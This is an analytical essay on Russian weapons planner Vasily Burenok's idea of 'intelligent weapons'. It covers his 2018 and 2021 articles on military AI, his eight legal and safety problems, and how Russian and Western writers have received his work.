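# Vasily Burenok's idea of intelligent weapons and the future of war

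## Who Burenok is and the 2018 article on weapons that reason

Intelligent weapons (in Russian, *razumnoe oruzhie*) are weapons that can reason about a situation, not just follow a prewritten program. Vasily Burenok, a Russian major general in the reserve and a weapons-planning scientist, has argued since 2018 that such weapons will change warfare. That year, he and two colleagues published a journal article with the idea in its title. In 2021 he wrote about what artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons would require and what could go wrong with it, and from 2024 he turned to writing about battlefield robots.

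Western analysts take Burenok seriously. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, a comparison of Chinese and Russian military writing, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) call him the leading Russian theorist of military AI. In *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, Fink (2021) finds a lot of breathless Russian media coverage of AI weapons but very little serious analysis, and counts Burenok's work as an exception.

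### A weapons planner

Burenok was born in 1957 in the Chernigov region of Ukraine and trained as an engineer. According to the biography on the website of his journal, Armament and Economics, he graduated from a military engineering school in Kaliningrad in 1979, finished evening studies in electronic engineering in Moscow in 1984 and completed senior courses at the General Staff Academy in 1997. He served in the Defence Ministry's 46th Central Research Institute and directed it from 2002 to 2014. In 2011 he also became president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences (RARAN), a state academy for weapons research.

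Fink describes both bodies as studying how Russia should develop and buy its future weapons. Burenok specialises in what Russians call programme-target planning, in which planners start from the tasks the armed forces will have to perform and work back to a long programme of research, development and purchases. Burenok, Lavrinov and Babkin (2026) explain in *The New Look of the Weapon System* that the main instrument is the state armament programme, and that defence firms carry out its assignments through the state defence order.

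Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, describes Russian military innovation as largely top-down, with state research institutes and design bureaus at the centre of work on autonomy and robotics. Private firms play a smaller part than they do elsewhere, so state planners' views have more influence. An article from such an institute can therefore matter to procurement, even if it is about a weapon that does not exist yet.

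It is hard to say how much more influence Burenok has had. The best evidence that his ideas can reach policy concerns precision strikes, not AI. Fink credits him with leading research, over a decade before her review, on "strategic deterrence through the use of force", the use of such strikes to manage the escalation of a conflict. That concept entered Russian doctrine. The evidence is weaker for AI. Puranen and Kukkola note that in 2021 AI became a declared priority of the armament programme for 2027 to 2033, but they do not trace that decision to Burenok. They also warn that the debates in Russian military journals do not fully match what the Defence Ministry plans for. Through the 2010s, while theorists wrote about futuristic wars, the ministry kept developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence.

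Burenok's current posts are uncertain. Fink called him RARAN's president in November 2021, the latest dated confirmation of that post. Burenok signed *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* that year as an academician of RARAN. The journal's undated biography lists him as RARAN's president and the journal's editor. He was still publishing in the journal in 2026, when he signed *The New Look of the Weapon System* as a doctor of technical sciences and professor, with no post listed.

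### Automation, autonomy and command

Writers on this subject, in Russia and elsewhere, often confuse automation, autonomy and AI, but Nadibaidze distinguishes them. An automated system follows fixed steps from a defined starting condition to a defined end, which makes it predictable. An autonomous system does a job that a person would ordinarily do, without detailed rules for each step, and its behaviour is harder to predict. AI is a computer's ability to perform tasks that people associate with intelligent beings. Engineers can use AI to make a weapon more automated or more autonomous, but a weapon can be either without it.

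Weapons vary in autonomy, from machines that an operator steers by remote control to machines that, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most writers reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for the latter. The Russian Defence Ministry's working definition is much wider and covers any uncrewed equipment, except munitions, that performs military or support tasks by remote control, autonomously or by a mix of the two. A demining robot that a person drives by radio would qualify, so Russian announcements about "autonomous" weapons may refer to remotely controlled machines.

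Nadibaidze, citing the newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, describes a 2021 experiment that falls somewhere in between. A drone found a target and sent the coordinates to a ground vehicle. The vehicle decided whether to attack while a human operator watched through the machines' cameras.

Command and control means directing forces rather than firing weapons. It includes gathering information, giving orders and checking results. Soviet and Russian officers have long used automated control systems for parts of this work. Puranen and Kukkola describe the most developed of these as expert systems, programs that apply predefined rules. They can help plan an operation but do not learn from it.

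Burenok defines AI by contrast with systems like these. According to Puranen and Kukkola, he identified its three marks as intuition, adaptability and self-learning. Their source is an eleven-page 2018 item in the defence magazine *Arsenal Otechestva* ("Arsenal of the Fatherland"), titled "Artificial Intelligence: Problems and Solutions", which they list under the magazine's name with no author. Nadibaidze records that in March 2018 the Defence Ministry hosted an AI conference with almost the same title, together with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences. The item may be a report on that conference, with Burenok among the speakers, but the only evidence for this is the similar titles. It is second-hand evidence of how Burenok understood AI in 2018. It does not show when he began to speak of intelligent weapons, because Puranen and Kukkola do not connect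 it with the phrase *razumnoe oruzhie*.

Intuition is harder to test for than the other marks. An engineer can check whether a machine copes with an unfamiliar situation or improves with practice, but it is much less clear what would count as intuition. In Fink's summary of his 2021 article, Burenok distinguishes AI from automated control systems mainly by its adaptability and self-learning, and the summary does not mention intuition.

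### "Reasonable Arms"

Burenok, R. A. Durnev and K. Yu. Kryukov gave the idea its name in their 2018 article "Razumnoe vooruzhenie: budushchee iskusstvennogo intellekta v voennom dele", roughly "Reasoning armament: the future of artificial intelligence in military affairs". It opened that year's first issue of Armament and Economics, on pages 4 to 13. Burenok is the journal's editor-in-chief, so publication there is weak evidence that anyone outside his circle found the argument convincing.

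Fink and Nadibaidze cite the article without describing its argument. Fink mentions it in a note to show that Burenok had written about AI before 2021. Nadibaidze cites page 11 only to show that Russian military experts do acknowledge risks from AI, and does not say which risks the authors had in mind. Neither reports a definition of intelligent weapons, stages of development, or a dated forecast from the article, so attributing any of these to it would require checking the text itself.

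If Nadibaidze's citation is accurate, Burenok and his co-authors were already discussing risks in 2018, which suggests that the warnings about military AI he published in 2021 were not second thoughts. The cited page comes towards the end of the 2018 article, whose title looks forward to reasoning armament. Durnev also continued to write about the subject. Puranen and Kukkola list a 2023 article in RARAN's own journal, with Durnev as lead author, on the need to assess the risks of AI technologies.

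The title is awkward to translate. *Razumnoe* comes from *razum*, "reason" or "mind", and the same adjective appears in *chelovek razumny*, the Russian name for Homo sapiens. It can also mean "sensible", which probably explains the journal's own English version, "Reasonable Arms", but an English reader will take that to mean moderate arms or a fair quantity of them. Fink's "Smart weapons" usually refers in English to guided bombs and missiles, which can hit a target without reasoning. Nadibaidze's "Intelligent Armament" comes closest to the Russian.

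The printed title also uses the noun *vooruzhenie* (armament), which means the whole stock of weapons and military equipment, rather than *oruzhie*, which means a weapon or weapons. Russian planners use it in the phrase *sistema vooruzheniya*, "weapon system", which is broader than the English term suggests. Burenok and colleagues quote the *Great Russian Encyclopedia*, which defines it as functionally linked weapons complexes, individual models and supporting equipment, with a single organisation and common control, for the tasks the system has to perform. To someone who plans at that scale, "reasoning armament" could mean an army's equipment reasoning as a connected whole, not just a clever missile. The title alone does not establish that meaning, but the translation "smart weapons" excludes it.

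AI was already a fashionable subject in Moscow when the article came out. President Vladimir Putin had said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Since 2014, the Defence Ministry had been working to make 30% of combat power robotic, meaning partially or fully autonomous, by 2025. But weapons that reason were still a forecast in 2018, as the Russian army had no such equipment. Even in January 2022, Nadibaidze found that most Russian combat robots were still in research and development, and that those in use were remotely controlled.

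### Forecasting past the horizon

These three authors were working on forecasting that year. In the same issue they published a model of how the defence industry might diversify. The second issue of Armament and Economics (2018) opened with their method for "over-the-horizon" forecasting of weapons development, and in the third issue they set out a questionnaire for polling experts as part of that work.

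The article on AI appeared before the work on forecasting, so the order of publication does not show that the idea of intelligent weapons came out of the forecasting project. The group may already have had the forecasting method, or writing about AI may have persuaded them that they needed one. The titles show only that the same small group published on both subjects within a year.

Burenok's interest in distant forecasts is older and better documented. In 2010 he published *Технические и технологические основы развития вооружения и военной техники* ("Technical and technological foundations of the development of armament and military equipment"), which explains why a planner would worry about weapons nobody has thought of yet. He argued that every weapon depends on some basic industrial technology, such as smelting metal from ore. Once smiths can make a metal sword, soldiers can ask for a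 longer or stronger one, and the smiths will improve their craft to supply it. But nobody could have asked a Stone Age armourer for a light, sharp, strong sword made of stone. Similarly, nineteenth-century armies demanded guns with more range and accuracy and got them through better drilling, rifled barrels and new steels, but no one thought to demand shells that guide themselves to the target.

New basic technologies come from the fundamental study of matter, and an army cannot obtain them on demand. Burenok therefore thought it fairly easy to predict weapons that use known scientific principles and only need to be engineered, but extremely hard to predict weapons when the idea for them does not exist or is still very vague.

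He added that a technology must be mature enough for ordinary use before it can change how people fight. If metalworking had stayed too difficult, people would have kept fighting with stone axes, however attractive a metal sword might be. Once both sides have mastered the same technology, the advantage passes to whoever better foresees the next war and equips for it. His example is the French artillery of the Napoleonic period, which gained a good deal from standard calibres.

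Burenok reported that historians disagree about how far single inventions drive changes in warfare. Williamson Murray and Allan Millett listed decisive inventions, from bronze to the nuclear reactor. Martin van Creveld thought such a list was impossible because military art had drawn on too many sciences at once. He instead divided history into four ages, the last of them an age of automation that began in 1945. Burenok's position is nearer to Murray and Millett's. He concluded that a new basic technology or a fundamentally new invention drove these changes in each period.

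This theory helps explain why he would treat AI as more than another improvement to existing weapons. In 2021, in Fink's translation, he called it a "fundamental technology" that could change the nature of armed struggle, which puts it in the same class as bronze and gunpowder in his 2010 theory. But the condition about maturity also applies to AI. Nadibaidze judged in 2022 that Russia was better at automation and remote control than at putting machine learning into weapons, and that it depended heavily on foreign semiconductors. By Burenok's standard, a country in that position could foresee intelligent weapons well before its industry could make them.

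## The 2021 article: what makes a weapon intelligent and what it requires

Three years after the article on reasoning armament, Burenok published "Artificial intelligence in the military confrontation of the future" in the April 2021 issue of *Military Thought* (pp. 106–112), the flagship journal of the Russian General Staff. This time he was writing for senior officers and outside his own journal. This account is based on Fink's review, which summarises the article and translates long passages of it, and not on the Russian text.

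Burenok began by complaining that it had become fashionable in the Russian media and in military writing to use the term "AI" for anything with automated control, even a device that runs a few simple commands. He argued that true AI is immeasurably harder to create than the most complex control system, and that confusing the two can draw effort away from creating true AI.

The complaint still applies. According to the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a bibliography that recommends a shared glossary, a lack of common language complicates even countries' internal discussions of AI. Writers outside Russia also conflate automation with AI. A month after Burenok's article, Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* (2021) introduced Russia's automated control systems as an "AI-linked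 concept". Www1.ru's *Iskusstvennyi intellekt kak cast rossiiskogo oruziia* (2025) includes among its examples of AI in Russian weapons air-defence systems that identify threats, rank them during a mass raid and fire automatically. A program could do all of that with fixed rules, for example by calculating when each missile will arrive and firing at the nearest first, so the behaviour does not alone show that a system is AI in Burenok's sense.

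### Automation and intellectualisation

Burenok contrasted the automation of fixed steps with "intellectualisation". He described an intellectualised system as one that decides in a way "similar to a person". It can make decisions under serious uncertainty, using incomplete information of different kinds, while the situation keeps changing. It also adapts and learns, by which he meant that it can improve its own software and even program itself for situations that its existing algorithms do not cover.

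Suppose the programmers of an automated air-defence battery expected aircraft and missiles (the example is not Burenok's). They set it to ignore anything slower than 100 kilometres an hour, because slow objects on radar are usually birds. One night, twenty slow drones approach a fuel depot. The battery works as programmed and does nothing, because its programmers never thought of slow drones.

An intelligent battery would have the same radar data, and perhaps also a microphone that picks up engines and a map that shows the depot. No single piece of this information would be conclusive, but birds rarely fly straight towards a fuel depot at night, at constant speed and with engine noise. The battery would calculate that the objects are probably drones, and would fire or alert its crew. Afterwards it would rewrite the speed rule so that it could respond faster to the next raid.

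Rewriting the rule is the hardest step to build and the most dangerous. No engineer has tested the new version, which might make the weapon fire at a slow civilian aircraft. Burenok closed the article by warning that letting systems change their own algorithms is "a very risky path".

Many weapons now sold as AI probably do not meet his definition. According to www1.ru, one version of Russia's Lancet attack drone has a homing head that can recognise and hit targets with little or no help from an operator. If engineers trained the recognition software beforehand and then left it unchanged, as is usual, the drone can recognise a tank at an angle that nobody programmed in, but it does not learn from the flight. It would meet the definition's requirement for handling uncertainty but not the one for self-learning. Fink reports no rule from Burenok for weapons that meet only part of the definition,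 which are probably the most common.

The distinction was not new. Fink calls it familiar, and Puranen and Kukkola find almost the same wording about uncertainty, incomplete information and changing situations in other Russian military articles from 2021 and 2022. Burenok's contribution was to use the distinction as a test of what should be called AI.

### Why weapons are easier than command

Burenok thought algorithm-based weapons were easier to develop than automated command of troops, because a weapon's task is much narrower. A homing missile has to find a certain kind of object and stay on it, while a commander has to decide what a whole force should do when reports are missing and many things are happening at once. Burenok argued that similar situations do not recur in combat, so nobody can write algorithms for every case. Automation could therefore only prepare information for a commander,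 who still had to make the decision.

The history of Soviet automation loosely fits this ordering. Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* dates the first automated control systems to the 1950s, alongside the missile programme, with systems for aviation, the navy and the ground forces coming later. But the Soviet army also had few of these systems and too little communications and navigation equipment, so the difficulty of command was not its only obstacle.

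Burenok's argument works against fixed rules but is weaker against AI as he defined it, because a system that learns can apply old lessons to new situations that are similar enough. A better argument for his conclusion is that data on command is scarce. A weapons designer can photograph a tank a million times, but an army has only a few wars to learn command from, and its records of them are full of gaps.

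Weapons and command also become less distinct once a weapon chooses its own targets. Later in 2021, in *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, Burenok asked how an AI system would tell combatants from non-combatants in the same place. Telling them apart requires judgement and is much harder than recognising a tank.

In 2026, Burenok still held that battles do not repeat. He and colleagues wrote that commanders can no longer run operations from a template based on earlier ones, because each operation is in effect unique. They attributed much of an operation's success to the creativity of the people who plan it.

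### The claim that AI will have the leading role

Burenok's central claim in the article is that AI "can radically change" armed struggle and "the whole essence of power confrontation between states", and that AI systems will have the "priority role" in this confrontation. He counted economic, information and cyber war as forms of it.

The first part is about what AI can do, while the second is a prediction and so needs more evidence. Even the second is a weaker claim than saying AI will decide who wins, because a technology can have the leading role on both sides of a war and give neither an advantage. Burenok's 2010 theory of weapons development allows for this.

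Burenok's evidence that AI will have the leading role appears to be the breadth of its possible uses. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* also translates what is almost certainly the same passage. In that version it begins with "Thus" and summarizes his review of how militaries could use AI. But a long list of uses shows only that AI could affect most of what an army does, as electricity does. Burenok would also have to compare AI with other things that decide conflicts, such as industrial output, manpower and nuclear weapons, and Fink reports no such comparison.

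Burenok gave reasons for separating AI from automation, for ranking command as a harder problem than weapons, and for preferring narrow systems. He offered little support for his claim that AI has the leading role, especially in economic conflict. His list of military uses includes cyber and information war but not economic war.

Other Russian officers made equally large claims at the time. Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff Academy, wrote in January 2021 that AI was contributing to new ways of using the armed forces, up to what Fink translates as "a global military campaign". Puranen and Kukkola also found Russian estimates, including Zarudnitskiy's, that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective. Fink's review of Burenok contains no such estimate, which is probably to Burenok's credit, since it is hard to see how anyone could have measured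 this.

### Nine uses and the worldwide priorities

Burenok listed nine areas in which armed forces could use AI. In the table, "robotic complex" means an uncrewed machine and its control equipment.

| Area | What AI would do |
|---|---|
| Condition of equipment and sites | Forecast and prevent accidents at military facilities |
| Robotisation | Give robotic complexes various levels of autonomy |
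| Reconnaissance and information support | Combine many sources into one picture of the combat zone and the enemy's options |
| Command and control | Develop commands as the situation changes |
| Forecasting | Predict political and military developments and the enemy's likely actions |
| Cyberspace | Attack enemy networks, find weak points in friendly ones and stop intrusions |
| Information warfare | Conduct propaganda and counter-propaganda online, including with bots |
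| Logistics | Plan technical support and deliveries of spare parts and supplies |
| Weapons design | Work out what future weapons will look like from technical documents and trends |

By 2021, Burenok was writing about more than weapons that reason. Only robotisation aims to make weapons more autonomous. Most of the other uses involve processing information, and an army could adopt several of them without owning any intelligent weapons.

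He also described what he saw developers working on worldwide. They were building information systems to help commanders assess a situation and direct fighting in real time. They were simulating combat with many interacting software agents to estimate how well a weapon or a force would perform. They were also writing programs to read unstructured technical information and estimate what a scientific advance would do for materials, electronics and production. Burenok's interest in these programs is natural, since his job is planning weapons and he worries about technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

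His priorities for military AI were closer to the battlefield. They included combining sound, voice, optical and electronic intelligence to classify threats and identify targets, and matching targets to the weapons best able to attack them. He also listed the control of groups of robots and crewed machines, including swarms in the air and at sea, and of very small satellites. He expected that in the fairly near future AI would run drone swarms that could destroy or disable an enemy's equipment.

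Burenok made bolder predictions about quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. He expected them to enable AI to design new weapons, materials and even strategies for waging war. He also thought a working quantum computer might break an enemy's military encryption almost instantly. But known quantum methods mainly threaten the public-key schemes that computers use to exchange keys, and are much less effective against the ciphers that then encrypt the messages. Such codebreaking also does not depend on AI, so it adds little to the argument for intelligent weapons.

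Burenok called all this a "new technological race" and named the United States and China as leading participants. He described American programmes for self-learning systems, countering enemy autonomy, and cyber and propaganda operations. According to Fink, he wrote nothing about China's work and avoided comparing American developments with Russian ones.

### Five tasks to solve first

Burenok thought developers in Russia and elsewhere still had five large tasks ahead of them. Fink calls the list daunting and expects the work to take considerable time.

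One task Burenok describes is to formalise knowledge of the political and military situation, worldwide and in particular regions, by putting it into a form that a computer can process. An experienced analyst knows, for example, that an exercise near a border is more worrying if the army has brought field hospitals. Burenok's approach also requires formalising a great deal of other political, technical, psychological and organisational knowledge. He wanted the resulting systems to identify threats and work out responses, but also to help reduce tension.

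Developers also have to model human reasoning. Burenok wanted researchers to study how people reach decisions in combat from mixed information, describe those processes formally and turn them into programs. This resembles the way programmers build expert systems, which is odd because Burenok had just distinguished AI from following written rules. The developers of general-purpose language models instead trained them on enormous amounts of text, without first writing down how people reason. But developers often cannot explain why such a model recommended one plan over another, and an officer who has to sign the order may want that explanation.

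The next item on Burenok's list is dialogue in natural language. A specialist should be able to talk to the system in ordinary words while solving a problem, and to give it informal commands in extreme situations where lives are at risk. A command such as "Leave that one, hit the one behind the barn" contains no coordinates, so the machine has to know what the speaker is looking at to carry it out.

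To plan and control combat, a system must combine the knowledge it already stores with a constant flow of reconnaissance, maps, survey data, weather reports and information about water. These sources can disagree. A map may show a ford that last night's rain has made impassable, and a scout's report that the crossing is safe may be six hours old. *Russian thinking on AI integration* also covers Russian authors who point to the volume, diversity and contradictions of the data that military decisions require.

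Burenok's remaining task for the system is to train and update itself as it works, and to generalise the skills it gains. After the night raid, the air-defence battery should learn something about slow drones in general, not just about twenty objects near one depot. It has to generalise enough to recognise the drones in the next raid, but not so much that it shoots at birds.

An army could not do all this with programmers alone. Some of the other requirements Burenok named are knowledge from several fields besides the military one, a continuous supply of data, and a human specialist to work with the system. He also called for "responsibility in creation".

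The tasks also create other demands, though Fink does not attribute them to Burenok. If reconnaissance, mapping and weather services all feed one system, they have to agree on data formats and on who may see what. Russian authors have since proposed an AI-based "Unified Information Space" for the armed forces, which Puranen and Kukkola describe as a way to give commanders more reliable information in closer to real time. To model officers' reasoning, researchers would need experienced officers to explain their decisions candidly, including the bad ones, which a military hierarchy may not reward. And if a weapon can rewrite its own software, someone has to test each new version, be able to restore the old one and decide whether other units should get the change. This may be the hardest demand to meet in wartime, when the pressure to skip testing is greatest.

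### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Burenok expected military AI to stay narrow. He argued that it made no sense to build a system that could handle a wide range of tasks, as a person does, because it would take too much labour to create and be inefficient to use.

The argument about the cost of creating such a system has not held up. Companies built general-purpose language models mainly for civilian customers, and one model can now translate a document, write software and summarise a maintenance manual. An army can use such a model without paying for all of its development. Companies were already investing heavily when Burenok wrote. His later 2021 article put American companies' spending on AI development in 2020 at about $100 billion.

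Models of this kind can also control robots. Google DeepMind showed this in 2023 with RT-2, a model trained on images and text from the web and then trained further to control a robot arm. RT-2 could follow some instructions and handle some objects that did not appear in its robot training data. A broad system can therefore do at least some physical work for which Burenok would have expected engineers to build a narrow system.

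Natural-language dialogue is no longer the obstacle it was in 2021 either. General-purpose models can hold a long technical conversation, ask for clarification of an unclear instruction and turn a loose request into a plan. The remaining obstacle is the part of Burenok's requirement about extreme situations. A model that converses fluently in an office may still misunderstand a frightened soldier over a bad radio link, and that mistake could kill someone.

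Burenok seems to have thought that someone might still build a broad system. Later in 2021 he worried about "strong" AI, which would be close to human reason and able to improve itself. He wrote that it did not yet exist, but he asked what would be left for people to do once it could make better goods and art than they could.

Still, there is a good case for narrow systems in weapons, based on cost and reliability. Burenok and colleagues cite an estimate that a manufacturer could produce a thousand simple strike drones for the price of one cruise missile costing millions of dollars. Soldiers expect to lose such drones, so every extra component must be worth its price, and a drone doesn't need general knowledge to hit a truck. Errors are also more dangerous in weapons than in office work, since an armed robot that misreads an instruction near its own troops may kill them.

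Jamming strengthens the case. The largest language models run in data centres, so a weapon that relies on one needs a radio link that an enemy can cut, while a small on-board program needs no such link. Burenok and colleagues describe drones that fly a preset route in near radio silence and correct their course only at the end, so an enemy can jam them only during the last leg of the flight. Following a preset route is automation rather than intelligence. The drones are hard to jam because they communicate so little, and a cheap machine can do that without reasoning.

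These objections apply less strongly at a headquarters, which can have cables, ample power and officers to check an answer before anyone acts on it. General-purpose models may therefore be useful in command, which Burenok considered harder to automate, before they are useful on board an expendable drone.

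## Burenok's eight legal and safety problems and the Russian discussion

Burenok returned to the dangers of military AI in August 2021, in a talk at Army-2021, the Defence Ministry's arms fair. He turned the talk into *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, a four-page article in that year's fourth issue of *Izvestiya RARAN*, his academy's journal. The article is about international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight and protects civilians, the wounded and prisoners. He argued that robotic weapons with elements of AI do not yet ensure compliance with this law, including its bans on attacking medical staff and the water, heating and electricity networks that civilians need to survive.

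Burenok cited American drone strikes as evidence. Pakistan's defence ministry reported in 2013 that 317 strikes since 2008 had killed at least 67 civilians. Burenok also cited a 2014 figure from the campaign group Reprieve, which he reported as 28 civilians killed for every terrorist. Reprieve had counted 1,147 people killed in attempts on 41 named men, and had not established that all the others were civilians. People flew those drones and chose their targets, so the strikes are poor evidence about weapons that choose targets themselves.

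Burenok then listed eight problems, some of which depend on strong AI, the human-like kind that he said did not yet exist.

| Problem | What Burenok asked | Does it depend on strong AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | How can a system contain all the limits of humanitarian law and keep to them? | No |
| The "judge" | Who answers for a war crime that a machine decided on? | No, but strong AI makes it harder |
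| The "bad parent" | How can states stop developers who ignore the law, for instance for rogue states or terrorists? | No |
| Hacking | How can an army guarantee that nobody plants malicious software? | No |
| "Mental stability" | What if jamming, radiation, blasts or bullets drive the machine mad? | Yes |
| "Bad upbringing" | How can engineers keep self-improvement within acceptable limits? | Yes |
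| Humane conduct | How will a system spare medics, the wounded and people surrendering? | No |
| Motivation | Why would soldiers keep learning if AI does most of the work? | No for soldiers, yes for humanity as a whole |

Weaker systems already have versions of the two problems that Burenok tied to strong AI. If a blast cracks a camera or jamming throws off satellite positioning, ordinary software keeps calculating from false data. Engineers can test for this by feeding the system bad data and checking that it stops, but it is much less clear how anyone would test a machine for madness.

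Software can also learn bad behavior without being close to human reason. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racist abuse from its users within a day of its release in 2016. The simplest protection is to freeze the software before the weapon goes to the troops. But then the weapon cannot learn in the field, so it would not count as intelligent by Burenok's definition.

Burenok noted that some specialists expect AI to repel hacking attacks by itself, but said there was no convincing proof of this while strong AI did not exist. He considered only malicious programs planted in the system. A decoy that fools the recognition software can do as much damage without the enemy breaking in.

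Humane conduct is probably the hardest problem for weapons that armies can build today. Colonel of Justice E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer, discussed it in an August 2022 article in *Military Thought*, which appears in English in CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022). He wanted rules on when a system must stop an attack, for instance when an enemy soldier shows a white flag, raises his hands or is wounded. Developers can fairly easily train software to recognise raised hands. But a wounded man lying in the grass may look exactly like a man lying down to shoot, and the law protects the wounded man only if he has stopped fighting.

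Burenok's motivation problem concerns people, and aviation offers some support for it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots can erode their skills. Babenkov, Bavula and Mukhitov (2022), in *Correlation of Personnel Training Needs with the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, instead expected AI to increase the need for training. They wanted the armed forces to start training knowledge engineers and network operators immediately, and to teach them to compare answers from several models and never trust one blindly. Both predictions could come true in the same army if a few specialists learn more while most users learn less.

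### Who answers for a machine's crime

Burenok wrote that until now it had always been possible to find and punish whoever committed or ordered a war crime, as at Nuremberg. If a machine decides to use force unlawfully, the culprit might be the developer, the commander or someone else. Some specialists would hold the commander responsible, but Burenok doubted this was right, because a commander cannot control such a system, especially one with strong AI.

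Lawyers can reasonably reply that, in most cases, the commander answers for the decision to use the weapon. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Russia, prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A commander who knows that a system is beyond control therefore breaks the law by sending it into a town, just as he would by firing unguided rockets into the same streets.

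The reply is weaker when the commander had no reason to expect trouble. Suppose a weapon passes its tests, rewrites its software in the field and then shoots at an ambulance. A criminal conviction usually requires proof of intent or knowledge, and here there may be neither. Commanders can also be held liable for crimes they failed to prevent, but that doctrine covers crimes committed by human subordinates. The state would still owe compensation for what its forces did, even if nobody was guilty. So Burenok found a real gap, but mainly in criminal liability for weapons whose behaviour nobody could foresee, and a state can avoid it by not fielding such weapons.

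Glukhov also discussed self-learning weapons. In CNA's translation, he argued that a developer cannot answer for a program that has since modified itself, and that a user cannot fully control a system whose rules he does not know. He wanted the law to divide responsibility between the state, the military command and the manufacturer. He also argued that without specific rules on military AI there can be no offence, because the Russian constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not offences at the time. That goes too far, since deliberately killing civilians is already a crime, whatever the weapon. Russian lawyers were still debating who is responsible for the unlawful use of autonomous weapons in 2025, when Evseev (2025) reviewed the most common views in *"The Beautiful Far-Off"? Artificial Intelligence and International Crimes*.

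### The remedies and the Pentagon's principles

Burenok, following other specialists, called for an international agreement and domestic rules on how states develop, test and adopt military AI. These would require developers to build in technical safeguards that guarantee compliance with the law. He also wanted states to agree to act against and prosecute developers who deliberately ignore the law. He did not describe the safeguards or say who would inspect them.

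Nadibaidze reports that in UN talks Burenok's own government rejected any new regulation of autonomous weapons and warned against "hasty decisions" that could hinder technology, though it accepted that people must keep control of the machine. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Russia could more easily accept an agreement against rogue states and terrorists, since it would expect it to restrict only others.

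Puranen and Kukkola record that in 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces. But *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article by Buravlev and Vetoshkin in Burenok's journal, still listed a standard for military AI as work to be done.

Burenok summarised four ethical principles of the US Defense Department: staff remain responsible for AI, developers minimise bias, personnel understand how the systems work, and the department can switch off a system that does not work as intended. He dismissed them as a declaration of good intentions with no mechanisms for putting them into practice.

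The department adopted five principles in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Burenok's list leaves out reliability, which requires explicit, well-defined uses for each system and testing of its safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life. He took the list from a Gazeta.ru news report, so the omission may not be his. The omission matters because testing is the closest thing to a mechanism in the five principles.

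His criticism still holds for the principles themselves, which provide for no inspector and no penalty. The department also had a binding internal rule, Directive 3000.09, which since 2012 has required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the department wrote the directive and can rewrite it, so it is not an outside check. Nadibaidze notes that Russia's own AI ethics code, which companies and other organisations signed in October 2021, was also voluntary.

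### Google, Maven and Minab

In describing the "bad parent" problem, Burenok assumed that the present developers are fairly good parents. He wrote that military AI was being developed in developed countries, and that these countries treat humanitarian law with a fair amount of respect. He gave the example of Google, which, after employee protests, withdrew from two Pentagon projects, Maven and JEDI, and adopted a rule against developing weapons technology.

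This was a poor example even in 2021. Burenok described both projects as work on autonomous combat systems, but Maven used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and JEDI was a cloud-computing contract. The restraint also came from only one company, under pressure from its staff, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the promise not to work on weapons.

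The software company Palantir's Maven system has since been used in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. It helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India (2026) reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so Maven's part in the strike remains in dispute.

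A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at once, and planners may have prepared the list long before, so the rate alone does not show that the checks were inadequate. But at that pace, even without strong AI, a person could formally approve every strike and have very little time to consider each one. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the legal question about Minab is the old one of what the people who approved the strike knew and what they should have checked.

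Evidence from Russia also counts against Burenok's assumption. He gave electricity networks as one example of what armies may not attack, but in March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network.

### What other writers took from Burenok

Russian authors who cite Burenok on AI use his April 2021 article, mostly for its definition. Gnatik (2024), a philosopher at RUDN University in Moscow, quotes the definition at length in *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Gnatik also calls Burenok the president of RARAN, three years after Fink did, but may have taken that description from the 2021 article. Glukhov names Burenok when warning readers not to confuse AI with automated control. Glukhov's questions about responsibility and surrender closely resemble the eight problems, but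 he does not credit Burenok with them, and a military lawyer could easily have thought of them independently.

The other citations are less substantial. Buravlev and Vetoshkin cite the April article once, together with another paper, in half a sentence on military-technical policy. Babenkov and colleagues cite it in passing before a list of technologies, and later cite a 2009 book that Burenok co-wrote. Their article appeared in *Izvestiya RARAN* only two issues after Burenok's article on the eight problems, but they do not cite that article, and neither do Gnatik or Buravlev and Vetoshkin.

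The term *razumnoe oruzhie* caught on even less. Babenkov and colleagues do not use it, and Gnatik, Buravlev and Vetoshkin refer instead to "intellectual" weapons, in quotation marks.

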